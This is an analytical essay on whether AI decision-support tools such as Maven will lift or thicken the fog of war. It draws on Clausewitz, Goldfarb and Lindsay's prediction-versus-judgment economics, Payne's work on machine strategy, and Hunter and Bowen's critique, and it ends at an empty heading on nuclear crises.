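# Whether AI will dispel or deepen the fog of war in military command

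## What is the fog of war, and why do people expect AI to lift it?

The fog of war is a commander's uncertainty about the situation, the enemy's intentions and the likely results of an action. Military writers usually pair it with friction, meaning the accidents, errors, delays and fatigue that make real operations depart from the plan. Both ideas go back to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon and whose unfinished treatise *On War* appeared in 1832. Armies have since tried to get more information, and get it sooner, by using telegraphs, aircraft, radar and satellites. Some soldiers, officials and companies now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remove much of a commander's uncertainty, while many scholars of strategy argue that it will shift the uncertainty elsewhere or add to it.

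### Fog, friction and the trained eye

Clausewitz, in *On War*, calls war "the province of uncertainty" and reckons that a commander cannot clearly see three-quarters of the things on which action depends. The German text describes these things as lying in a *Nebel*, or fog, of uncertainty, which an older English translation renders as "clouds". But the exact phrase "fog of war" never occurs in the manuscript, according to *The fog-horn of war*, an essay on the metaphor from Geographical Imaginations. The historian Eugenia Kiesling, in "On War Without the Fog" (2001), argued that Clausewitz rightly put much more emphasis on friction than on fog. In the chapter on friction, Clausewitz uses fog to mean literal weather, which stops a battery from firing on time or a report from reaching the general. In the chapter on theory, he compares a commander's knowledge to twilight, where things look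 larger and stranger than they are, as they do in fog or moonlight.

The phrase owes some of its modern fame to Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War. At the end of Errol Morris's 2003 film *The Fog of War*, McNamara said it means that war has too many variables for the human mind to comprehend. A machine able to handle more variables would be the natural remedy for that problem, but the problems Clausewitz himself described are harder to solve.

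Clausewitz warns that most information in war is contradictory, false or doubtful, and that fear multiplies the falsehoods. Contradictory reports at least make an officer stop and check. The danger is greater when reports agree, each adding detail to the last, until the officer acts in haste on a picture that proves entirely wrong. Even true reports can leave a commander less certain as he learns more, because they arrive piece by piece, and a new fact can unsettle his plan without being enough to replace it. Anyone who builds software to merge many reports into one clean picture faces both problems.

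A good commander relies on *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, to get through the fog of war. Earlier writers used the term to mean an eye for ground and timing. Clausewitz extends it to the mind's eye, meaning "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long reflection. The commander also needs resolution, the courage to act on so faint a glimpse of the truth. Rapin, in *Clausewitzian Coup d’Oeil*, treats *coup d'oeil* as an extraordinary intuition, different from the tact of judgement, which Clausewitz thought officers acquire through experience.

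Friction comes from the army itself. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," Clausewitz writes, because an army consists of individuals, and the least important of them can delay the whole. The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916, shows how friction limits what a commander knows. British telephone lines stopped at the edge of no man's land, and the generals lost track of their own battalions. Geographical Imaginations reprints an airman's account of one remedy, in which an aircraft flew over at 3,000 feet sounding a klaxon and the infantry lit red flares to mark their positions. This had worked well in rehearsal, but in battle the men would not light the flares because they drew enemy fire. The men were least willing when things were going badly, which was when headquarters most needed to know where they were.

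### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Fog" covers several kinds of uncertainty, and a tool that reduces one may do nothing for another. One kind concerns facts, such as where the enemy's tanks are or whether a bridge still stands. The answer already exists, and a good enough sensor could in principle supply it. Another concerns the choices of an opponent who watches and reacts. A third concerns one's own side, including whether the battalion will arrive, whether the software has labelled a truck correctly, and what the government wants from the war at all. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay build their account of military AI on that last question. Clausewitz himself makes part of this distinction, listing the enemy's "living reaction" and the "uncertainty of all data" as separate peculiarities of war.

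The historian Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, explains why better measurement does not remove uncertainty about the opponent. In a linear system, output changes in proportion to input and the whole equals the sum of its parts, so an analyst can cut a problem into pieces, solve each and add up the answers. In Beyerchen's reading of *On War*, Clausewitz saw that war has neither property. For instance, a lost battle damages morale, soldiers with low morale desert or leave their weapons behind, and those losses damage morale again.

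Part of the argument concerns precision. Clausewitz likened the theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, and Beyerchen describes what a pendulum does there. It obeys Newton's laws, yet it swings through a long, tangled path that nobody can reproduce, because an immeasurably small difference at the start sends it another way. In systems of this sort small errors grow roughly exponentially, and the time T for which a forecast stays useful is about

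T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate and λ the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, a sensor ten times as precise buys a little over three more days of forecast, and the next tenfold improvement buys only the same again. No one has a value of λ for a military campaign, so the formula is an analogy. It also leaves the optimist some room. Beyerchen grants that one can foresee the general kind of pattern, and that computers opened nonlinear problems to numerical attack. On this argument prediction has a horizon, which AI may well push outwards.

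The argument from interaction seems to hold up better against AI. Clausewitz compared war to two wrestlers, and Beyerchen points out that neither could hold his position without the other's counterweight. A satellite can photograph an armoured brigade but not a decision its commander has yet to make, which depends partly on what the commander thinks the other side has seen. Better sensors even add to the difficulty, because an enemy who learns what they can detect will hide, disperse or build decoys. In April 2026, Shaheer Ahmad applied Beyerchen's argument to AI in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. Ahmad argued that systems that learn from past data suit radars and missile guidance, but that opponents abandon past patterns, as India and Pakistan did in their 2025 crisis.

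### What AI does for a commander, and the case for optimism

Most military AI relevant to command is decision-support software, which gives a commander assessments, targets or options and leaves the decision to a person. It marks objects such as tanks and launchers in drone video that no analyst has had time to watch, and links radar returns, photographs and intercepted calls that concern the same vehicle. With large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, it can also condense a night's intelligence into a page and draft possible courses of action for the staff to compare. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, whose main software integrator is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform that draws on many data feeds, including automated target recognition.

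People hoped technology would lift the fog of war before they looked to AI to do it. In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), Admiral William Owens, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that sensors, networks and precision weapons, joined in a "system of systems", would let American commanders see almost all of a large battlefield. His promise concerned facts and the location of one's own units. It went badly, and Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, quotes a commentator who concluded that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war. The Dutch columnist van der Hoeven (2024) recalls the same expectation at the turn of the century and adds that disinformation grew along with the information.

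AI optimists have a good reply to this history. The planners of the 1990s learned to collect data faster than anybody could read it. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense (2021) that the result was tents full of staff on telephones and dozens or hundreds of people watching video for targets, while the commander could not tell which data were good and which were missing. Groen wanted machines to watch the video and send short automatic updates on each unit's position and supplies. The commander would then look down from what the article calls a "virtual hilltop", with something like the coup d'oeil of a general who could see the whole field. "It's not going to turn everybody into a Napoleon," Groen said. Most of this addresses uncertainty about facts and about one's own side. Groen also suggested that AI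 could simulate what would happen "if I move left", but that is a claim about the opponent, and he offers much less support for it in the interview.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, add that commanders can have too much information. They cite research finding that decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse. So AI should condense what flows up from the field and send back down only what each level of command needs. Their argument fits Beyerchen's reading of Clausewitz, in which fog is largely overload and distortion. Such filtering also gives the software great influence over which information never reaches a captain.

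Their most striking figure is for speed. Processing satellite images for strike recommendations once took twelve hours, and with Maven it takes less than a minute. Speed of this kind does reduce uncertainty about facts, because facts go stale. A vehicle that covers 30 kilometres in an hour could be anywhere within 360 kilometres of its last known position after twelve hours, and within half a kilometre after one minute. (The satellite must still pass overhead and somebody must still approve the strike, so the real gain is smaller.)

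By 2026 this had become official policy. A Pentagon directive made AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the plan to link the forces of every service and of allies, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The U.S. Army, which held a week of instructor training on Maven that February, says the system is meant to improve situational awareness and speed up decisions. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported in September that all US combatant commands use it, and Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* says NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June. Wide adoption is evidence that institutions believe these promises of better information and faster decisions, which is weaker than evidence from the wars of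 the 2020s that the picture is in fact clearer.

A more modest claim, and one harder to refute, is that the fog need not vanish as long as the enemy has more of it. Ukraine's defence AI chief told Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, that whichever system has more data and understands it better gains the advantage.

Lacey (2026) makes the most extreme version of the case in *Humanity's Last Order*. Lacey expects AI to have complete control of the decisive early battles of future wars, and expects any military that insists on human approval to lose. This prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035 even on cautious assumptions. As evidence of the trend, Lacey says that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding a language model brought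 a further tenfold gain.

The argument from speed is a better answer to Beyerchen than it first appears, because it does not require anyone to predict the opponent's choice. A side that acts fast enough gives the opponent no time to choose, as the German army did with the French high command in 1940. But this works only while one side has the faster machine. If both systems are equally fast, the two sides are back in the wrestling match, reacting to each other faster than either human commander can follow.

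### The first replies

Before AI entered the debate, the American defence analyst Barry Watts disputed the promise of the 1990s. He argued that friction persists because it comes from human limits, from information that commanders cannot get when they need it, and from the nonlinearity of combat. He thought technology could shift the balance of friction between the two sides but not eliminate it. He later suggested measuring friction by how long a decision cycle takes and how many workable options a commander still has. Those measures are more favourable to AI than his thesis is, because the software is designed to shorten decision cycles and generate options.

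In the Vietnam War, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, believing that North Vietnam would give up once it lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Units had reasons to report high numbers and often could not tell dead fighters from dead civilians. Even an accurate count would have misled commanders, because the outcome depended on how many losses the leaders in Hanoi would choose to accept, which a body count could not reveal. An AI system that produced such counts faster would repeat the same mistake more quickly. Optimists about military AI like to quote the number of targets processed per day, which has some of the same appeal as a measure of progress.

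Hughes, a US Air Force pilot, argued that AI may thicken the fog in four ways. First, militaries respond to every gain in capability by asking more of the individual. As fighter aircraft became easier to fly, pilots got more sensors and weapons to manage. Second, faster weapons shorten the time for decisions, so a human's approval becomes a formality. Third, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, further weakens the human check. Fourth, deception gets easier because an enemy can fool the machine as well as the officer. Engineers had already painted a toy turtle so that an image classifier identified it as a rifle. That example is old, and Hughes expected better testing to fix some such faults, though never all.

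In a RAND wargame that Hughes describes, when human players withdrew forces to calm a crisis, the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. When players moved forces forward to show resolve, the machines tended to treat this as a sign of imminent attack. A commander in that position has to guess how the enemy will interpret a move, how the enemy's AI will interpret it, and how the commander's own AI will interpret the response. Uncertainty about facts may therefore fall while uncertainty about the opponent and one's own side rises. Hughes expected this because machines look for statistical correlations, while people try to work out what an opponent intends. That contrast is weaker now that language models reason in words about an adversary's motives, and Kenneth Payne examines whether they do it well enough for strategy. Even if they do, the commander still has to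 anticipate their interpretations as well as those of people.

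## Why would better prediction make human judgment more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a machine that identifies targets better than a staff officer to make the officer more important. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, because prediction needs both to be useful and both are scarce in war. They had worked out much of this argument in an essay for the Brookings Institution, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

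### A decision in four parts

Goldfarb and Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Suppose a drone films a road. The film is data. Software marks a shape in it as a rocket launcher, which is a prediction, because they use the word to mean filling in missing information about the present as well as the future. Judgment means deciding how much destroying a launcher would be worth, and how bad it would be to hit a farmer's lorry instead. The action is the crew firing or holding its fire. Officers know roughly the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

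In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an article for The National Interest, Goldfarb and Lindsay use the choice to carry an umbrella to distinguish prediction from judgment. A machine can predict rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it, and more weather data won't reveal those preferences.

"Judgment" has a wider meaning in ordinary speech. Soldiers who praise an officer's judgment often mean a knack for reading a situation, like the coup d'oeil that Clausewitz admired. On Goldfarb and Lindsay's definitions much of that knack counts as prediction, which a machine might learn. They reserve for people the choice of aims and limits, such as the mission and the rules of engagement. (The scholars Hunter and Bowen object to AI in command on other grounds, to do with how machines reason from incomplete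 evidence.)

AI is the latest in a long series of technologies to take over human work in war. Engines and long-range weapons mechanised action, and sensors and networks later automated much of data collection. Each time, people's work shifted to other tasks. Guided bombs let a small force do what once took massed fire, but only if somebody worked out exactly where to aim, so command became more complicated. Software now does part of that work. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human work to shift again, towards deciding what to predict and how to act on the prediction.

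### The economics of complements

When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Economists call such goods complements, and they find the same pattern in work. In the late 1970s, the spreadsheet automated bookkeepers' recalculations and made accountants more productive.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model how better prediction affects the value of judgment. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always yields S, and a risky one, which yields R if it is right for the situation and r if it is wrong, where R > S > r. The decision-maker does not know which of two situations has arisen, or whether the risky action would be right in each. They learn the first through prediction and the second through judgment, which takes time and effort.

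Let v be the chance that the risky action is right in any given situation, and suppose that taking it blindly is a bad bet. With neither prediction nor judgment, the decision-maker plays safe and gets S. Perfect prediction alone still gives only S, because it is no use knowing the situation without knowing what to want in it. With both, the expected payoff rises to

vR + (1 − v)S

minus the cost of the time spent judging. To put invented numbers on it, let S be 0, R 10, r −100 and v one half, with the two situations equally likely and judgment free. Prediction alone adds nothing. Judgment alone is worth 2.5, because the decision-maker dares to act only when the risky action is right in both situations, which happens a quarter of the time. Together they are worth 5.

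In the model, better prediction does not always make human judgment more valuable. If judging is very slow, nobody bothers with it. If it is quick enough, a decision-maker would think through both situations in advance anyway, so prediction saves thinking. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment become substitutes in this range.

People can also write some judgments down beforehand. A machine can then handle common situations, where somebody already knows the right response. It can also handle the most obscure ones, because nobody can predict them and the best response is therefore a fixed default. That leaves people with the cases in between. If software can recognise m kinds of situation and people have written rules for k of them, human judgment covers the remaining m − k. Better AI raises m, but it may also raise k by giving engineers more human decisions to study and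 turn into rules. Whether human judgment becomes more important depends on whether m grows faster than k, which the model does not determine.

### Two officers and one vehicle

A single strike shows how this might work in war. The numbers are again only an illustration. Destroying a hostile vehicle is worth +10 and holding fire is worth 0. Officer A values the destruction of a civilian vehicle at −100, officer B at −400. If p is the probability that the vehicle is hostile and L is the size of the loss from hitting a civilian one, a strike has an expected value of

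10p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(L + 10). So A strikes above 90.9 percent confidence and B above 97.6 percent.

| Confidence that the vehicle is hostile | Value of striking, by A's values | Value of striking, by B's values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −12 | −72 | Both hold |
| 95% | +4.5 | −10.5 | A strikes, B holds |
| 99% | +8.9 | +5.9 | Both strike |

At 80 percent, the army need not decide whose values are right, since both officers would do the same thing. At 95 percent it must decide, because holding fire gives up 4.5 if A is right and striking loses 10.5 if B is right. At 99 percent, both officers would again make the same choice. Better prediction therefore raises the value of judgment only over a certain range. Goldfarb and Lindsay's broader claim also requires that easier prediction bring many new cases into that range. This is plausible, because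 software that can search a whole province will find far more doubtful vehicles than a patrol can.

Better prediction can also make outcomes more varied. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016), an early draft of the economists' theory, showed that prediction lets people make riskier decisions. Neither officer kills any civilians at 80 percent, but at 95 percent A does so in one strike out of twenty, which is an improvement by A's own values.

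If a headquarters can fix A's −100 in advance for every vehicle, one judgment covers thousands of strikes, and power moves up the chain of command. If the right number depends on whether the road leads to a hospital, or whether ceasefire talks began that morning, somebody near the front has to set it each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second case to be common in war. Junior soldiers would then need to understand the politics of the conflict and repair the software, while politicians would get drawn into tactical detail. Decisions could even slow down, because more people would be able to object.

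Some lawyers would reject the exercise. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that turning context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow a commander's judgment. But an officer who strikes at 95 percent has implicitly put some limit on the value of the civilian's life, and writing that limit down at least lets A and B discover that they disagree.

### Why war is short of data and agreement

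Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that whether a machine can take over a task depends on how much good data there is and how easily people can say in advance what they want. A table in their 2020 essay gives a military example for each combination of these two conditions.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
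| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

Automation is most dangerous when the goal is clear but data is sparse. An army that wants to destroy launchers can easily program that goal into a weapon, but the weapon's training data may contain too few examples for it to tell a launcher from a lorry. By contrast, people are less tempted to automate strategy and command because they look difficult.

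Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that some tasks have good data and clear goals because of institutions, the shared rules and standards that let people cooperate. An online shop has millions of similar sales to learn from, a payment system that records them all, and a plain measure of success. War fails most of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell think favour machine learning. Each war has features that no earlier war shared, its goals shift and provoke dispute, and commanders have to explain their decisions. Only tolerance for error looks easier to meet, and even that disappears in a hostage rescue or a nuclear crisis. Another condition is that the thing being learned should not change quickly, so AI will undermine a condition for its own success if it speeds up war, as its supporters hope.

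The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of an attack, and that nobody could test the system realistically before it had to work. Military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

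Lindsay concludes that "AI, to put it glibly, is an economic product of peace." Its best military uses should therefore be in the parts of an army that most resemble a peacetime office. This prediction is useful because it can be tested. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, expects armed forces to adopt AI agents over the next few years in logistics and maintenance, which fits Lindsay's account well, and in offensive cyber operations, which fit less well because they involve a live opponent. But a cyber attacker can practise on copies of common software and can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so the data are better than one would expect in war. The table should be applied to individual tasks, and Lindsay doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category.

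Lindsay has been less reliable on the pace of technology. He wrote in 2023 that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be." Three years later, every US combatant command was using Maven. Maven's spread makes the history of failed AI projects a weaker guide than he took it to be, though it does not refute the argument about institutions.

### What opponents will do

The economists' model has only one decision-maker, which Agrawal and colleagues list among its gaps. In war, an opponent can change the problem as soon as a machine has learned to solve it.

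If enemy fighters start travelling the way civilians do, software that learned last month's pattern could still show 95 percent when only 70 percent of the vehicles it marks this way are hostile. Officer A, who strikes at 95 percent, would then see the expected value per strike fall from +4.5 to −23. A much smaller error would also do harm, since A loses on average by striking whenever the true figure is below 90.9 percent. B, who holds fire at 95 percent, loses nothing. But if the software shows 99 percent when the true figure is 70, B strikes too, at an expected value of −113, so an enemy gains more by fooling a machine that has earned more confidence.

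The officers in this case need to doubt the number. Their values have not changed, and better judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's narrow sense would not save them. Goldfarb and Lindsay give soldiers the job of checking whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, but that work is closer to prediction than to judgment. Their conclusion that people become more important seems to rest on both kinds of work, while their economic argument directly supports only the value of judgment.

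Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to go beyond disguise. An enemy can corrupt the data a system learns from, spread disinformation, and choose tactics that present the other side with morally harder targets. It can also attack the agreement that clear judgment depends on. If A and B were allies instead of two officers in one army, the enemy would benefit from creating cases between 90.9 and 97.6 percent, where one ally wants to strike and the other refuses, and from publicising the results. Goldfarb and Lindsay infer that wars fought with AI could be longer and more ambiguous, even if individual engagements become faster.

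Their evidence for longer wars is thin. Writing about Ukraine in 2022, they suggested that AI was helping to prolong the war by strengthening Ukraine's ability to resist. The AI they meant was mostly used in the background, for cyber defence, intelligence analysis and social media, and its effect is hard to separate from that of Western weapons. Lindsay also cites research on Pakistan, where militants attacked civilians more often when they were under drone attack. He interprets this as an attempt to hurt an enemy that risks no soldiers of its own. But people flew those drones remotely, so the research is more about fighting from a safe distance than about AI.

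The side using AI can adapt too. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* describes two software engineers who worked directly with an army unit in wartime and quickly improved a program for finding camouflaged targets. If the engineers can retrain the software in a week and the enemy needs a month to invent a new disguise, the software will be right most of the time. Parnas's main objection to a missile shield was that its engineers would never have that week. Most wars last long enough for retraining, though it still takes skilled people, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would point out.

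By 2024 Lindsay had become more cautious about AI's overall effect. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) uses a standard theory in which two states bargain over a prize such as territory. War destroys part of the prize, so both states should prefer a deal unless they are uncertain about, for example, who would win. Lindsay examines how AI would affect power, costs, demands and uncertainty, and finds that it could have several conflicting effects at once.

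Reducing the losses from war can make war more likely. As an illustration, suppose each side thinks it has a 55 percent chance of winning, so at least one is too optimistic. If each expects to lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, each will settle for 45 percent, and a deal is possible. If robots cut those losses to 2 percent, each holds out for 53 percent, and no division satisfies both, even though they are no more uncertain than before. Better intelligence might correct their estimates, but many AI capabilities work only if they stay secret, and an enemy cannot take into account a strength it does not know about. Lindsay calls the net effect indeterminate, which is easier to defend than the earlier expectation of longer wars.

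### Do people judge well, and must it be people?

Even if better prediction makes good judgment more valuable, officers may not have it, since a thing can be valuable because it is scarce. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge this and cite research on the psychological obstacles to clear judgment. In their own account of Ukraine, human judgment was important but failed. They argue that Russia's leaders went badly wrong in 2022 less because of poor data than because the leaders were so insulated.

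*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) reports experimental evidence of a related weakness among national security professionals. When they estimated probabilities themselves, putting a number on the estimate magnified their overconfidence, especially among the poorer performers. Officers make the same kind of estimate when they consider whether a machine's 95 percent should really be 70 percent, although this is prediction rather than judgment in the narrow sense.

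The US Army has at least endorsed the principle. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), an Army monograph, says that replacing military judgment with faster computation will not create an advantage in decision-making. But in March, Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

Large language models are a harder case for this argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay treated machine learning as a technology of prediction in 2022, before anyone could ask a chatbot to draft a commander's aims and compare three plans for achieving them. Lindsay argued in 2023 that judgment remains human because generative AI also relies on statistical prediction. But relying on prediction does not limit what the models can produce. If a model writes a usable set of rules of engagement, it has proposed how much each outcome matters.

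Agrawal and colleagues based their case on the practical claim that AI in 2019 could not infer what a person values, except in simple experiments in closed settings. This has become less true. Developers now train language models on people's preferences between answers, a crude way to learn values. An army could ask officer B about a few hundred imaginary strikes and have software estimate the −400 from the replies. In the model, k would then rise, and the machine could do more of B's work. Lindsay left this possibility open in a 2022 interview with Georgia Tech, asking when judgment would be automated and whether parts of it never could be.

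I think the strongest part of the argument is about authority. Software may be able to work out what different people want, but somebody still has to decide whose values the army will act on, and answer for that choice. New situations are also difficult, because people may have no settled view of them until they arise. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, leaves judgment to people but accepts that AI will improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts.

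Even so, people may stop using the authority they keep. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, warns that AI produces plausible plans that hide where judgment is required. A gap in a rough human draft often shows where the staff could not agree. A polished plan may have A's −100 built into its list of targets, and a commander could approve it without noticing there was a choice to make.

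## Can a machine supply strategic judgment?

A language model can draft a commander's aims and plans, but good strategy also depends on reasoning about an enemy who is reasoning about you. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, doubted in his book *I, Warbot* (2021) that machines could do this well. In 2026 he tested three language models and found that they did much of this kind of reasoning, with some alarming results.

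### Tactics, strategy and creativity

Payne argues in *I, Warbot* that machines excel at tactics, which is about winning a particular fight, and falter at strategy, which concerns what the fighting is for and how the other side will respond. In a November 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said a strategist has to work out what the other side is thinking, what it intends, how hard it will fight to keep what it has, and "What do I want, even?" He said machines struggle with these questions, which call for creativity, imagination and empathy. He found it "entirely plausible" that software would direct a whole theatre of operations, but he expected people to keep a role in strategy for the rest of his life.

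Only the last of his questions requires judgment as Goldfarb and Lindsay define it, which is deciding how much outcomes are worth. The others require predictions about another mind. A machine could become good at such predictions without having any view of what a war is for, and experiments can show whether it predicts well.

The first of Payne's two main reasons for doubt is that machines have no body or emotions. He reads Clausewitz as a "proto-psychologist" who saw that a gifted commander decides partly by instinct, and he thinks emotion contributes to those decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarizes the book as claiming that AI lacks the "embodied, emotional substrate" of human strategic judgment, "for better and for worse." A machine that has never felt fear may misjudge how a frightened opponent will act, but it also will not panic.

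The second reason comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, as when a chess player discovers an opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Revolutionary France arguably did this in 1793, when it introduced mass conscription to fight rivals who relied on much smaller professional armies. According to Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review of Payne's book, machines excel at exploratory creativity, only seem to combine ideas, and are incapable of transformational creativity.

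Salisbury supports this by wrongly saying that Go programs probe every possible outcome. Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, far more than any computer could examine. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning, and it looked ahead mainly along the promising lines. This selective search is closer to a strong player's intuition than to brute force. When AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game, experts at first thought it was a mistake. The move still counts as exploratory in Boden's scheme, because it didn't change the rules of Go. The distinction is harder to apply in war, since nobody has written down all the rules.

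If machines explore and people transform, the two might work best together. Payne considers this in a thought experiment about a "Universal Schelling Machine", a blend of human and machine decision-makers that shares its name with the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats and bargaining. Salisbury reports that Payne ends with more questions than answers. The people might defer to the machine because they think it superior, or ignore it because it is not human. The machine might lack the common sense to follow their discussion. The enemy might also calculate risks differently if it learned that a machine was helping to make decisions, which matters because a threat works only if the enemy believes somebody will carry it out.

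In the interview, Payne's examples of successful partnerships were a choreographer and a musician who create with AI, and "centaur" chess, in which players consult a computer before each move. These examples are encouraging, but unlike in war, no one is trying to deceive the choreographer, and chess players can see all of their opponent's pieces.

### Induction and abduction

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that Payne concedes too much to machines, because command needs abduction at every level, including tactics, and machine learning offers only induction. Induction generalises from past cases. If the enemy's radios have gone silent forty times and a retreat followed thirty of those silences, then by induction the next silence has a 75 percent chance of preceding a retreat. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning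 the Duke of Wellington called guessing what was on the other side of the hill. An officer who hears the same silence and learns that lorries with bridging equipment have arrived behind the enemy's lines may guess that the enemy is about to attack across the river, even if no earlier silence preceded such an attack.

Hunter and Bowen say that more data or computing power cannot close the gap. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives one way to make their point exact, though it is not their own formulation. For an explanation H and evidence E,

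P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Evidence can raise or lower the probability of an explanation only once somebody has thought of it. If nobody has thought of the river attack, its starting probability P(H) is in effect zero, and it stays at zero however many reports come in.

Hunter and Bowen also criticize Payne for calling some aspects of war "less bounded" in one place and treating war as unbounded in another. They object that he mentions the limits Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved for mathematics and computing but does not explain how AI would overcome them. They consider the biggest hurdle to be undecidability, which means that for some problems no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 paper showing that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to have this property. This part of their argument is weaker, because no human can give the right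 answer in every case either, and a general needs only a good decision in the case at hand.

Hunter and Bowen also disagree with Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expect machines to do well where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Hunter and Bowen think plentiful data would not make a machine fit to command even a small action. But they welcome Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest in which a program beat an F-16 pilot in simulated combat. The program had adapted so closely to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

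The argument about abduction assumes that a system trained on past cases can only extrapolate from them. Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow" AI and held that general AI existed only in science fiction. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* extends the argument to generative AI, claiming that it cannot decide "in the face of the unknown and unknowable". But people also learn from past cases, and how a system learned does not determine what it can do. A language model told about the silence and the lorries can suggest several explanations, including a river crossing, but whether it can tell which is best is a harder question.

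### Hidden pieces and checked proofs

Fog of War chess is a good test of reasoning about a hidden opponent. Players see only the squares their own pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king, with no warning of check. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes the program Obscuro, which beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4. It had already won 97 of 100 completed games against weaker players.

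Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. On each turn it samples a few hundred of these, works out a good strategy for both sides given what each might know, looks further ahead along the lines that matter, and repeats this until its time runs out. It sometimes chooses at random among its two or three best moves, because an opponent could exploit a predictable player. It can also bluff. "I think that you think that I think" could go on almost forever, so Obscuro drops positions that matter only after several steps of this reasoning.

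Hidden information and a deceptive opponent are therefore not enough to defeat a machine, though the fast games, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, probably helped the computer. But Obscuro has an advantage no general has, because the rules fix which pieces can exist and how they move. The true position is always on its list of possibilities, and none of them has to start with a probability of zero. Both sides also agree on what counts as winning. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method relies on holding all the possibilities in memory and on using an ordinary chess program to evaluate positions. More complex games would need a different approach.

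Mathematics is a harder case for Hunter and Bowen. AI has proved major conjectures, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Proving an open conjecture takes an argument that nobody has written down before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only extrapolate. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt wastes only time and electricity. A commander can test a strategy in war only once, against an enemy who adapts to it, and historians may still disagree about whether the winner was skilful or lucky.

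Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do business strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but that asking a chatbot for the firm's next move is the wrong approach. An army could try to make its plans verifiable by testing them in simulations, but it would then depend on the simulation's assumptions about the enemy, which are usually what the commander is least sure of.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

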